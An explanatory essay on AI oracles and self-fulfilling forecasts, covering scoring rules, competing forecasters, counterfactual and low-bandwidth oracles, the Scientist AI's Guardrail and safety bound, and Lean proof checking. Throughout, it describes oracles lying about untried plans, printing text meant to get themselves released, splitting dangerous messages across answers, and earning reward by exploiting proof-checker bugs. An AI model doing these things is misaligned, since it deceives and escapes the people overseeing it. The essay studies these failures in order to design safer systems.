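For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best forecast as close to a fixed point as desired, if the forecast's influence has a known limit. The rewards in these rules grow exponentially with the probability. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for a small mistake near a probability of two-thirds, but only a few cents for the same mistake near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that any rule with this guarantee has a similar imbalance, and that no proper scoring rule gives the guarantee when there are three or more possible outcomes.

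Another approach is to score only the inaccuracy and leave out the unpredictability. In the bank example, a forecast of 0 would then have an error of 0.01 and the honest forecast would have none. Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate this error without knowing the true probability, but the estimate needs at least two outcomes that followed the same forecast under the same conditions. That is feasible for a hospital that makes the same prediction about many similar patients, but not for a single bank, which fails or survives only once.

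Developers can also keep the forecaster from comparing the consequences of different forecasts. Suppose the AI publishes 0 and the newspaper, looking at many similar banks, finds that 10% fail. The AI treats that rate as given and publishes 0.10 the next year. The failure rate rises to 16%, so the AI publishes 0.16, then 0.196, and its forecasts keep approaching 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this kind of retraining settles on a stable model if the forecasts' influence is weak enough and the measure of error is suitable. But if there are several fixed points, the starting point may determine which one the AI reaches, and that one isn't guaranteed to be good for the people affected.

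### Two forecasters and a choice of plans

A regulator trying to save a bank may only need to know what would happen under each rescue plan, not whether the bank will fail. Forecasts of this kind are conditional, and they can be correct even when an ordinary forecast can't. In the Covid example, the forecast that there will be an outbreak without distancing and none with it is true whatever the government decides. This works only if the forecast has no effect on the outcome except through the decision it mentions.

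Conditional forecasts bring back the incentive to lie in another form. Boeken and colleagues and Hudson both use an example from Othman and Sandholm in which a decision-maker picks whichever of two options has the better forecast. Suppose Plan A has a 50% chance of saving the bank and Plan B has a 25% chance. If the AI is honest, the regulator chooses Plan A, and the AI's expected squared error is 0.25. If the AI says that Plan A has only a 20% chance, she chooses Plan B, and the AI's expected squared error falls to 0.1875. Since nobody tries Plan A, nobody finds out that the AI lied about it.

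One remedy is to reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the regulator, perhaps with a small extra reward for accuracy. It then has no reason to talk her out of the better plan. But the regulator must be able to specify what she wants, which is often the hardest part, and the forecaster now has a stake in what she does.

Hudson proposes asking two or more forecasters and scoring each one on how much more accurate it is than the others, so that the scores always add up to zero. Suppose two AIs both claim that Plan A has a 20% chance. The regulator chooses Plan B, and neither AI has an advantage. If one switches to the honest 50%, and she judges each plan by its most favourable forecast, she chooses Plan A. The honest AI's expected error is 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest AI can expect the better score. Exaggerating Plan B's chances to get it chosen would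 fail in the same way, since an honest rival would be more accurate about Plan B.

The method works because both AIs predict the same event. If the event becomes easier to predict, both benefit equally, so neither gains an advantage. In the bank example, if the newspaper published the average of two AIs' forecasts and scored each on its squared error minus the other's, each would do best by reporting 0.25.

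Hudson proved that when the forecasters compete in this way, the regulator ends up with the plan she would prefer if she knew the true probabilities. He also proved that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and that the regulator sticks to a suitable way of combining the forecasts. Believing the more optimistic AI whenever two disagree works, but she may not want to do that. Averaging the two forecasts also works under standard assumptions about her preferences.

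The regulator must also describe the options in enough detail. Hudson's example is a professor who asks which restaurant would be best for lunch but not what to order. A forecaster could still influence the order by predicting that the professor won't enjoy the meal, which might lead to a cheaper and more predictable choice. A forecaster might also lie about plans the regulator rejects, as long as the lies don't change her decision.

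Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. When models trained with the usual objective could learn from their effect on the decision, they got better at predicting the outcome of the chosen action but worse at predicting the outcomes of the others. The simulated decision-maker stopped benefiting from further training. With the competitive score, accuracy and benefit both kept rising. Competition also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it, but nobody has shown that it works as well outside a toy environment.

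### A startup with three correct forecasts

The first bank example had only one fixed point, so an honest AI had only one forecast to give. With several fixed points, an honest AI could choose among forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank run in which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true. The 10% and 90% forecasts are equally accurate, with the same expected squared error, but depositors would much rather have the first.

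Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, considers a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer, which will affect how much they invest and how hard everyone works. If the oracle says 0.1, the chance will be 0.1, and the same holds for 0.9. An answer of 0.8 would also come true, but it is unstable, because a slightly higher or lower answer would set off a drift away from it.

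All three answers are accurate, so accuracy can't decide between them. Whichever rule the oracle uses to pick one, it settles something about the founder's future that her question left open, and Heitzig concludes that "choosing among them is an act". A capable system could learn to use that freedom to bring about outcomes that suit it, such as a world that is easier to predict. (Some oracle designs avoid the problem by forecasting what would happen if nobody read the answer, but Heitzig objects that the founder will read it.)

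Heitzig's solution removes the oracle's choice of what to report but keeps its influence, since people consult an oracle to be influenced by what it knows. The oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of one, and a fixed rule determines the set. The rule accounts for readers who might act on only part of the answer, such as an anxious investor who takes only the lowest figures seriously. It requires the set to contain exactly those probabilities that could result from someone acting on some part of it, and the oracle reports the smallest such set.

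One can build the set step by step. In Heitzig's example, the startup has a 0.40 chance if the oracle says nothing, so 0.40 goes in first. If people read "0.40" and act on it, the chance falls to 0.31, so 0.31 goes in as well. Acting on 0.31 alone leads to 0.23, and acting on both numbers leads to 0.27, so those go in too. The process continues until acting on any part of the set produces only numbers that the set already contains or is converging on.

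Heitzig proves that a smallest set always exists and is never empty. If the answer has no influence on the outcome, the set contains just one number, the ordinary forecast.

For the startup, the smallest set runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with scattered separate points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, even though both would come true if announced, because the process starts at 0.40, below a tipping point at 0.8. Answers between 0.1 and 0.8 lead to worse results than announced, so the results fall towards 0.1. An answer slightly above 0.8 would lead to a better result than announced, and the results would climb towards 0.9, but the process never gets that high.

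Heitzig offers an "even-handed" version that starts with 0.40 and all three self-confirming answers. It gives a range of 0.10 to 0.90, which treats the possibilities alike but is too wide to help the founder much. A third version requires the answer to be an unbroken interval. For the startup, that interval runs from 0.10, the forecast readers would reach by asking repeatedly, to 0.40, the figure with no forecast.

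### Whether influence without discretion is agency

Heitzig's rule does limit what an oracle could do with its influence. An oracle that follows a fixed rule affects decisions, but it doesn't choose its answer to bring about a particular decision, just as the statistics office that always reports deaths doesn't. If the oracle came to "prefer" startups that fail, because failure is easier to predict, the rule would still produce the same set from the same estimates.

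The oracle's answer depends on how readers would react. An honest forecaster has to take those reactions into account, or it could not find the bank's fixed point of 0.25. But an adviser who adjusts to readers' reactions may also be steering them. Adjustment is steering when its purpose is to bring about an outcome rather than to match what will happen. One way to check for steering is to ask whether the answer would change if a different outcome earned a higher score and readers' reactions stayed the same.

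The rule's protection depends on the estimates that go into it. Suppose the startup's chance without any forecast were close to the tipping point. An estimate of 0.79 would give a smallest set that reaches down to 0.1, and an estimate of 0.81 would give one that reaches up towards 0.9. A system that favoured one of these answers could get it by shifting a single estimate by 0.02. Heitzig proposes training the part that makes the estimates solely for accuracy and keeping the selection of the final answer out of its training. But the oracle needs an estimate for every answer it might give, and only the one it gives can be checked against what happens. Heitzig lists this gap, which also let the AI lie about Plan A, as an open question.

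Someone also has to choose the rule. In Heitzig's example, the formula puts the founder's chance of success at about 0.22 if she reads the whole of the smallest set, and about 0.41 if she reads the even-handed answer. The designers' choice between two neutral-looking rules therefore nearly doubles her chance. A plain forecast of 0.9 would have more than doubled it again and been just as true. Heitzig calls the choice of rule a real modelling decision. Unlike an oracle's choice in a particular case, people make it in advance, without knowing which founder it will help, and others can inspect it. That is a good reason to prefer it, but the designers now have the discretion that the oracle would have had.

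Removing discretion also doesn't prevent harm that nobody chose. In Merton's parable, no depositor set out to ruin the Last National Bank, but the rumour ruined it. A program that sells shares whenever the price drops below a fixed figure also acts without discretion. Heitzig's claim is most convincing as a claim about agency. An oracle without discretion isn't pursuing a goal through its answers, but it may still give an answer that ruins a good company.

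The founder might learn more from a conditional forecast, such as the startup's chance of success if investors put in the full amount and its chance if they pull out. She could show her investors both figures, and they could decide together whether to fund the startup. The forecast would still influence them, but the people with money and work at stake would make the choice that Heitzig doesn't want an oracle to make. This approach would work only if the forecast affected the company mainly through funding. If the lower figure discourages the founder, the startup's chance may fall to that level even with full funding.

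## Oracles built so that answers are not chosen for their effects

Heitzig's rule takes away an oracle's choice of answer. Other researchers have tried to change the reward instead, so that the oracle gets no reward for an answer's effect on its readers.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The imagined oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent and tries only to maximise its reward. At least one text it could print would lead people to release it from confinement, which would bring it the highest possible reward. If it can still earn rewards after people read its answer, it will print that text whatever the question was.

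Shutting the oracle down before anyone reads its answer would remove the incentive to choose answers for their effects, but also any incentive to give a good answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's "counterfactual oracle" keeps the shutdown and adds a way to reward accuracy.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

After the oracle writes its answer, a random draw determines whether people will read it. Usually, the oracle's task ends with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer. Occasionally there is an "erasure", which means nobody ever sees the answer. An automated system stores it, compares it with what later happens in the world, and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

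The reward is R = I_E × S(F, o), where o is the answer and F is the quantity in question, such as a company's profit next year. S is a proper scoring rule, which is highest on average when the answer is the expected value of F. I_E is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 if not, so only erased answers affect the reward. The best answer is therefore the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

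For the newspaper's bank, a false forecast of 0 beat the honest 0.25 under an ordinary score. Suppose the newspaper instead uses a counterfactual oracle and erases one forecast in 100, and that the bank has a 20% chance of failing when no forecast appears. When a forecast is erased, a forecast of 0.20 has an expected squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for a forecast of 0. In the other 99 cases, neither forecast is rewarded. The accurate forecast wins by only a small margin, but the oracle has no competing incentive.

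The oracle also gets no reward for writing a text designed to get itself released. If people read the text, the oracle's task has already ended with a reward of zero. If there is an erasure, nobody reads the text and the automated system marks it as a bad forecast. This works only if the oracle can't manipulate the automated system.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew the difference using arrows that show what influences what. For an ordinary forecaster of share prices, one arrow runs from the forecast to the price and another from the price to the reward, so the forecaster can gain by moving the price. The diagram of a counterfactual oracle contains two copies of the world. The answer influences the copy in which people read it, but the reward depends only on the copy in which nobody does, so the oracle gains nothing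 by influencing people.

These diagrams assume that a system acts as if it were maximising its training reward. They can show that a reward gives no incentive to manipulate readers, but not that a trained network has learned to pursue that reward.

### When people do read the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on unpublished predictions but not on published ones. Under this formula, 10.5 is the only prediction for that company that would come true once published. A counterfactual oracle will not give that answer, because it predicts what the profit would be if nobody saw the prediction.

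Heitzig objects that people who ask a question know they will read the answer, so an answer that assumes nobody reads it describes the wrong world for them. The founder in his startup example would be relying on a 40% chance of success that stopped being accurate once she and her investors read it.

The objection has little force when the answer hardly affects the event, and it is also weaker for warnings. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that when people ask about future risks, they want forecasts that will prove false because someone acts on them. An official deciding whether to respond to an epidemic can use a forecast of what happens if nobody sees the forecast. This is not quite the same as a forecast of what happens if nobody responds, because other officials may respond to other information.

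The automated system must also be able to check the answer. Asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if, after an erasure, someone tries the treatment and the system records the result. A question about the climate in 100 years would be no use for training, because the reward would not arrive for a century.

Repeating a question causes a subtler problem. If an erasure leaves the newspaper without a forecast, it might ask a second oracle. If the first oracle can predict this, its best answer is a forecast of what will happen after people read the second oracle's answer. The newspaper must therefore do without a forecast after an erasure, which may be hard when a bank is in trouble.

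Holtman proposed a version that never withholds an answer. The oracle works out its answer using a model of a world where people always see a blank screen, then shows that answer to real people. But real people never see a blank screen, so the oracle has no direct examples to learn from. Holtman suggested using occasions when people received the answer to an unrelated question, which was as uninformative as a blank screen. People who routinely consult a second oracle would be a problem here too, because the model would include those consultations.

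### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", lets people read every answer but limits the oracle to a short list of possible answers. In the extreme case the list is "yes" and "no", neither of which is likely to persuade anyone to release the oracle. This oracle gets its reward after people have read the answer and acted on it.

Suppose the list has 11 companies and the question is which one's shares will do best next week. The oracle earns 1 if its choice comes first, 0.9 if it comes second, and so on down to 0. If investors buy whatever the oracle names, it can score well by naming a company that its own answer will push to the top. The design therefore limits which effects are available, but the oracle can still choose an answer for its effects. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle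 said nothing.

The reward can be someone's subjective judgment. A charity could fund the research project the oracle picks and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. That lets people ask for things they can recognise but not define. It also rewards the oracle for whatever impresses the judges, much like training on approval.

A short list protects people only if answers can't combine. Suppose any 5-bit message is safe, so an oracle is allowed to choose among 32 answers. Two such oracles can together send any of 1,024 messages, and if neither gets its reward until both have answered, each could supply half of a dangerous message. A single oracle could do the same if its reward depends on a whole series of answers. People must therefore settle the reward for each answer before asking the next question.

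These restrictions make both designs awkward for scientific research, which needs long explanations and deals with many claims that no automated system can check.

### Recording that someone said it

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more general kind of oracle, called the Scientist AI, which would explain the world instead of acting in it. People could use it for research or to check what AI agents propose to do. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) set out the design and a safety argument in mathematical form.

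Language models learn from text that contains mistakes and lies and reflects its writers' aims. A model that learns to continue such text may also learn to write as though it had those aims. The Scientist AI would instead learn from data in which most statements are recorded as claims that someone made. If a company claims in a leaflet that a drug is safe, the record would state that the company made this claim on a certain date, which is true even if the drug is dangerous. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proved statements would enter the data as facts.

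In Austin's terms, most of the records report illocutionary acts. A web page containing the words "ignore previous instructions" becomes a record that someone wrote those words, so the system has no order to obey.

The system then has to infer whether the claims are true. To explain why the company called the drug safe, it must consider that the drug may be safe, as well as other explanations, such as the company's wish to sell it. The first explanation becomes more probable if it would also account for hospital records and other scientists' reports. A user can then ask how likely the drug is to be safe and get an estimate, instead of the sort of thing people usually write about the drug.

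The Predictor assigns these probabilities. Its target is the Bayesian posterior P_n = P_0(· | D_n), which combines a prior P_0 (starting probabilities) with the evidence D_n, a fixed set of n records, according to the rules of probability. Training reduces an error J that reaches zero only when every answer matches P_n. Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest because its answers depend on the prior and the evidence, not on the effects those answers would have. An honest answer can still be wrong, for instance because the evidence is thin.

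If each question has one correct answer, the oracle cannot pick the answer with the most convenient effects. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that this safeguard fails when a question assumes something the data rule out. The probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B. If B is impossible, the calculation is zero divided by zero, and any answer fits. The question "What would happen if nobody read the answer?" could have this flaw if the data show that somebody always does. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid it by actually erasing some answers before anyone reads them.

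### Training that ignores what answers bring about

In consequence-invariant training, no training signal depends on the effects of the model's deployed outputs. The data stay fixed during training, and developers may not reward, penalise, rank or select versions of the Predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of releasing its answers. This also rules out less obvious selection, such as the newspaper keeping whichever of its ten AIs has the best record. Later events may enter the data for a new Predictor, but only as ordinary observations.

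A company would find this rule hard to keep. It forbids training on users' thumbs-up ratings. The company would also break it by releasing two versions of a Predictor and withdrawing the one customers liked less, even if its engineers never touched the training code.

A Predictor trained this way can still predict consequences. Yudkowsky's imagined program chose a report because it predicted that the patient who read it would commit suicide. If someone asks the Scientist AI what would follow from releasing the same report, it should make the same prediction. But its training would not have favoured the report for that effect, and a separate check could use the prediction to withhold the report.

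The 2026 paper also defines consequence-invariance mathematically. Training that does not favor one future over another should run the same way if we swap the labels on possible futures that the prior treats alike and leave the past unchanged.

In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, a marker moves left or right along a line, and published forecasts influence each step. If swapping left and right makes no difference to the Predictor, it can't push the marker towards +5 from both sides, because it would then also have to push the marker towards −5. It could still push the marker towards 0, because the swap doesn't change the position of 0.

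So the mathematical condition rules out only some kinds of steering. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is a strong requirement and hard to test from a system's answers. They leave its exact relation to the plainer rule about training signals to future work.

### Deciding what to release

Someone or something must decide which answers people see, and this decision does take consequences into account. In the Scientist AI, a program called the Scaffold sends questions to the Predictor and releases or withholds the answers. The Predictor also serves as the Guardrail, estimating how much harm an answer might cause.

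People first define a harmful event H. The Guardrail then compares the log-odds of H if the answer is released with the log-odds if it is withheld, where log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p) and p is the probability of H. If releasing the answer would increase the log-odds by at least a threshold α, the Scaffold withholds it. Suppose α is 0.5 and H has a 1% chance if the answer is withheld. If releasing the answer raises that chance to 2%, the log-odds rise by about 0.70 and the Scaffold withholds the answer. If the chance rises only to 1.2%, the log-odds rise by about 0.18 and the Scaffold releases it.

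Fifty answers that each raise the log-odds of H by 0.1 would all pass this test, but together they could raise the chance of H from 1% to 60%. The safety argument must therefore separately assume that the total increase stays acceptable when the Guardrail uses the correct posterior. It also treats withholding an answer as the cautious choice, which may be wrong if the answer is a storm warning.

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts, which is an obvious difficulty for this design. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor only has to estimate what would happen after each possible release, and each of these estimates has a single correct value. The Scaffold then looks for a fixed point, an answer that matches the Predictor's estimate of what would happen if that answer were released. If there are several, it chooses by written criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest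 predicted chance of H. If there is none, it can choose the answer that comes closest.

This moves the choice out of the network but does not remove it. In Heitzig's startup example, forecasts of a 10% and a 90% chance of success would both come true. If H is the company's failure, the Scaffold would release 90%. If H is investors losing large sums, it might release 10%, because hardly anyone would then invest. Whoever defines H therefore helps decide whether the company survives.

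Heitzig proposes using his set-valued answers to fill this gap without favouring an outcome, though he notes that his rule produces a set of answers and the Scaffold releases only one. Even without his rule, people can inspect the Scaffold's criteria, whereas nobody can yet reliably read a preference from a network's billions of numbers.

### The safety bound

The Guardrail relies on the same Predictor whose answers it checks. If the Predictor underestimates the harm of a dangerous answer by enough, the Guardrail will let that answer through. Real training never reaches the correct posterior exactly, so Bengio and colleagues try to show that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor with dangerous errors. They call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers through the Guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a fixed limit, compared with releasing nothing.

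Their main theorem states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To define R_shell, they take the Predictors that random starting settings could produce and sort them into bands with similar training error. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share. To use invented numbers, if at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common, the chance of ending up with one is at most one in a million.

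The proof is short. In each band, the dangerous share before training is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. Averaging over the bands gives the result. It is harder to determine whether C_bad and R_shell are small.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually takes many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, a mental-health chatbot's replies go through a Guardrail. For the chatbot to severely harm 100 healthy users, the Guardrail might have to misjudge 100 replies to each user. If each misjudgment had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 occurring would be 10 to the power of −20,000. C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training never rewards a Predictor for causing H, so training could produce a dangerous Predictor only by accident.

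The enormous exponent comes from assuming independence, which the theorem doesn't require and which is unrealistic for a neural network. A single mistaken belief, such as that flattery never harms anyone, could cause thousands of similar misjudgments without coordination. The paper argues that broad errors tend to raise the training error and so put a Predictor in a different band. But R_shell is the worst case over all bands, including those with high error. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that dangerous Predictors might not be rare if the changes that barely affect training error tend to be harmful.

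Nobody can calculate R_shell or C_bad directly in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar training error, but a failed search would not prove the claim.

Readers who doubt the bound can rely on a weaker result. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the correct posterior, and it is then safe if the posterior with its Guardrail is safe. This result does not cover a Predictor that is still some distance from the correct posterior, as any system people could build would be.

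### Goals that nobody rewarded

A network might also develop a goal that its training never rewarded. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that the prior makes this unlikely, because it favours short theories and a hidden goal makes a theory longer. Ten extra bits of description make a theory 1,024 times less probable before the evidence comes in. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so it has nowhere obvious to store a long-term plan.

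The 2026 design adds an Explainer, which proposes statements that might account for an answer. The Predictor assigns each statement a probability, and those probabilities feed into the answer. This is meant to ensure that a hidden goal either appears in the explanation or causes mistakes that raise the training error. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network might hold beliefs it can't put into words. They say their bound would still cover a goal hidden in this way, because acting on it would require the same coordinated mistakes. That reply depends on the argument that such mistakes are rare.

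A commenter on the LessWrong post announcing the 2025 proposal, also called *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, was more sceptical. The commenter argued that several models of the world might fit the data equally well, and a superintelligent system could pick the one whose answers suited it without anyone noticing. The design is meant to prevent this by averaging over all such models, weighted by their probability. A perfect Predictor would not pick among them, but an approximate one might still favour some. The commenter thought the proposals did push systems away from agency, but that basically all of them would stop working at superhuman ability.

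### Whether acting on an answer makes an oracle an agent

The same commenter thought the proposal drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. Someone could train an AI to classify chess moves by quality, and it would become a chess player, without any internal change, as soon as people called its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications".

Another commenter replied that agency comes in degrees and depends on training. At one extreme is a system that takes many actions a second for years and is trained on a company's share price. Current language models trained by reinforcement learning are much less agentic, because they learn from outcomes over shorter periods. At the other extreme are systems trained on scores for the outputs themselves, regardless of their effects. Such a system could still turn out to be an agent by accident, but the commenter thought this much less likely.

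A third participant took the opposite view to its extreme, arguing that an oracle is an agent if people act on its advice in any way. The reply was that an agent's outputs are dangerous because the agent chooses them to bring about an outcome, even when people try to prevent it. Like the consultant who steered the ministry, an agent changes what it says if people change how they respond. Leaving aside self-fulfilling forecasts, an oracle trained for truth gives the same answer however people respond.

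The reply shows that using an oracle does not give it an aim, but not that every use is safe. As another commenter pointed out, someone might ask an oracle what code to put in a robot and then install whatever code it gives. The robot could then pursue an aim even if the oracle has none.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted the risk that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent with a loop like Tallinn's master program, if the loop also reported the result of each step. Even a single request for a plan can bring back some of the danger. Someone might ask which steps people probably took, given that they cured a disease within a year. The Predictor can describe the steps most likely to lead to a cure without having a cure as its goal, and those steps might include seizing laboratories. Bengio and colleagues rely on Guardrails and carefully framed questions to deal with such plans.

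Training a system without regard to outcomes is meant to avoid agency, but one commenter suggested that such a system might need more computing power to reach the same ability, and that the extra computing power could itself make agency more likely. Nobody in the discussion knew which effect would be larger.

### What the argument leaves out

The 2026 paper limits its safety argument to goals that arise within a single Predictor. The argument does not cover people who misuse honest answers, attackers who craft misleading questions, or rigged priors or datasets. It also leaves out dangers that the data do not reveal and harm from honest mistakes, and it does not show that several Predictors remain safe when they interact.

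The argument also does not cover agents built on the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues say that a Scaffold might combine the Predictor with an untrusted agent, and that the resulting system could be an agent even if the Predictor is not. This matters because one of the main uses they propose is checking agents' proposed actions. The argument may give reason to trust the Predictor's estimate of the risk, but it does not establish that the agent and its Guardrail are safe together.

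The paper reports no system that meets its requirements. It specifies what converting ordinary text into "someone said x" records must achieve, but gives no finished method for doing it. It also assumes that the Predictor will understand questions about truth correctly and that training will come close enough to the posterior. Researchers still have to test both assumptions.

A developer also could not meet the requirements just by adding a Guardrail to an existing chatbot, because the Predictor may learn only from the converted records and so cannot start as an ordinary language model. Bengio and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a language model is retrained with their method to see whether it becomes safer and more accurate, but such a model would not meet the conditions of their argument.

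## A proof accepted by a checking program

An honest oracle can still be wrong, so somebody has to check its answers. In mathematics, a program can do much of this work. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another later that day. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem, which remains unsolved. Both proofs came with versions for Lean, a proof-checking program.

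The permanent is a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. The proofs show that no method using only addition and multiplication can compute it efficiently, because the number of operations has to grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. A fixed power is enough for the determinant, whose formula differs only in some minus signs.

Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, considers a Lean check a considerably higher standard than mathematics journals normally require. Unlike any human approver, the checker also can't be persuaded to accept a proof.

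### How the checker decides

A much smaller theorem, that the sum of two even numbers is even, shows how this works. "Even" must first be defined in Lean, so let it mean that a number equals some whole number added to itself. A proof could then run as follows.

1. a is even, so a = m + m for some m.
2. b is even, so b = k + k for some k.
3. Therefore a + b = (m + m) + (k + k).
4. Rearranging gives a + b = (m + k) + (m + k).
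5. So a + b is a number added to itself, which is what "even" means.

Lean turns such a proof into one long expression in which every step names the rule or earlier theorem it uses. A small component called the kernel works out what each part of the expression proves, then compares the result with the theorem as stated. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that every proof has to pass the kernel. If line 4 ended in (m + k + 1) + (m + k + 1), no rule would justify the step from line 3, and the kernel would reject the proof even if the other lines were correct.

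The kernel's verdict does not depend on comments or the accompanying paper. Writing "this is obvious" beside line 4, signing the proof with a famous name or renaming m "lives_saved" would not change it. Framing does not change it either. Whatever follows from the premise that 200 of 600 people live also follows from the premise that 400 die, although one proof may need an extra line of subtraction. The kernel also applies the same rules to every line of a proof, whereas Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP has about 73,000 lines of Lean and OpenAI's about 440,000, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

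A proof doesn't have to be readable for a checking program to accept it. Three days earlier, the mathematician Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, made with Anthropic's Claude, as about 17 million lines of Lean with no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Lean users confirmed the next day that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis, though their checks did not explain why it is true.

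### Getting past the kernel without a proof

The kernel can itself have bugs. In 2026, Ramana Kumar produced a "refutation" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted because of a bug in its kernel. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive integer and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, points out that Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted the "refutation" too.

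Exploiting a bug in a proof checker is the closest anyone can come to persuading it. If developers trained an AI on whether the kernel accepted its proofs, a proof that exploited a bug would earn the same reward as a real one, much as a rare trick can get a worthless plan accepted. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked, but AI models have become very good at finding them.

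Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes one, con-leche, which comes with a proof that if ordinary set theory is consistent, so is any mathematics the checker accepts. Claude wrote both the checker and that proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. There is also a version in another programming language, in case the compiler that builds con-leche has bugs. Extra checkers help only to the extent that they do not share mistakes, as the Collatz case showed, but people can repair a checker and run every old proof through it again.

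Checking also means handling code that an AI wrote. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says Anthropic asked him to look at 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem. He put them in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of his computer, because such code could in theory delete all his files.

### What people still have to judge

The kernel verifies that a proof proves the formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement is the one they meant. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. On Xena, Buzzard shows a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false because it doesn't exclude zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

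People would notice that slip quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone defined "efficient method" so strictly that no method qualified, it would follow trivially that no efficient method computes the permanent, and the kernel would correctly accept a proof of a statement nobody was interested in. An approver who saw only the word "accepted" would be in much the same position as Conrad, the loan officer whose file contained somebody else's debt.

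Reading the statement can be a lot of work. In a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the difficult ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is the existence of a proof. That is reasonable evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, such as leaving a group off the list, but not against mistakes that would make it easier to prove.

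Readers can also take "checked in Lean" to mean more than the code proves. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for around 38 of these does not even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

Sometimes a program can also compare statements. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a comparator matched the theorem's statement to the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library, whose contents human experts check. The proof also used only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out "proving" the theorem by adding it as an axiom. But the comparison works only if people have already written and checked the right statement.

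A written proof and its Lean version can differ too. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The theorem still holds if the formal statement is right, but readers of the written proof may be following an argument that no program has checked.

People also choose the questions and decide what the answers mean. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called the theorem the most important result of the year in his field, for now, but he thinks a solution to P versus NP is still far out of reach. Aaronson raised his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96% and wondered whether a proof might come within a year, or even the next day. Both accepted the theorem, but how much to expect from it is a judgment that Lean's rules can't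 settle.

### Weaknesses that nobody would name

The VP ≠ VNP proofs mainly changed what experts believe, but a correct answer can also change what people can do. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

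The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They added that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and moved up their own switch to the post-quantum standards, previously several years away, to the first half of 2027.

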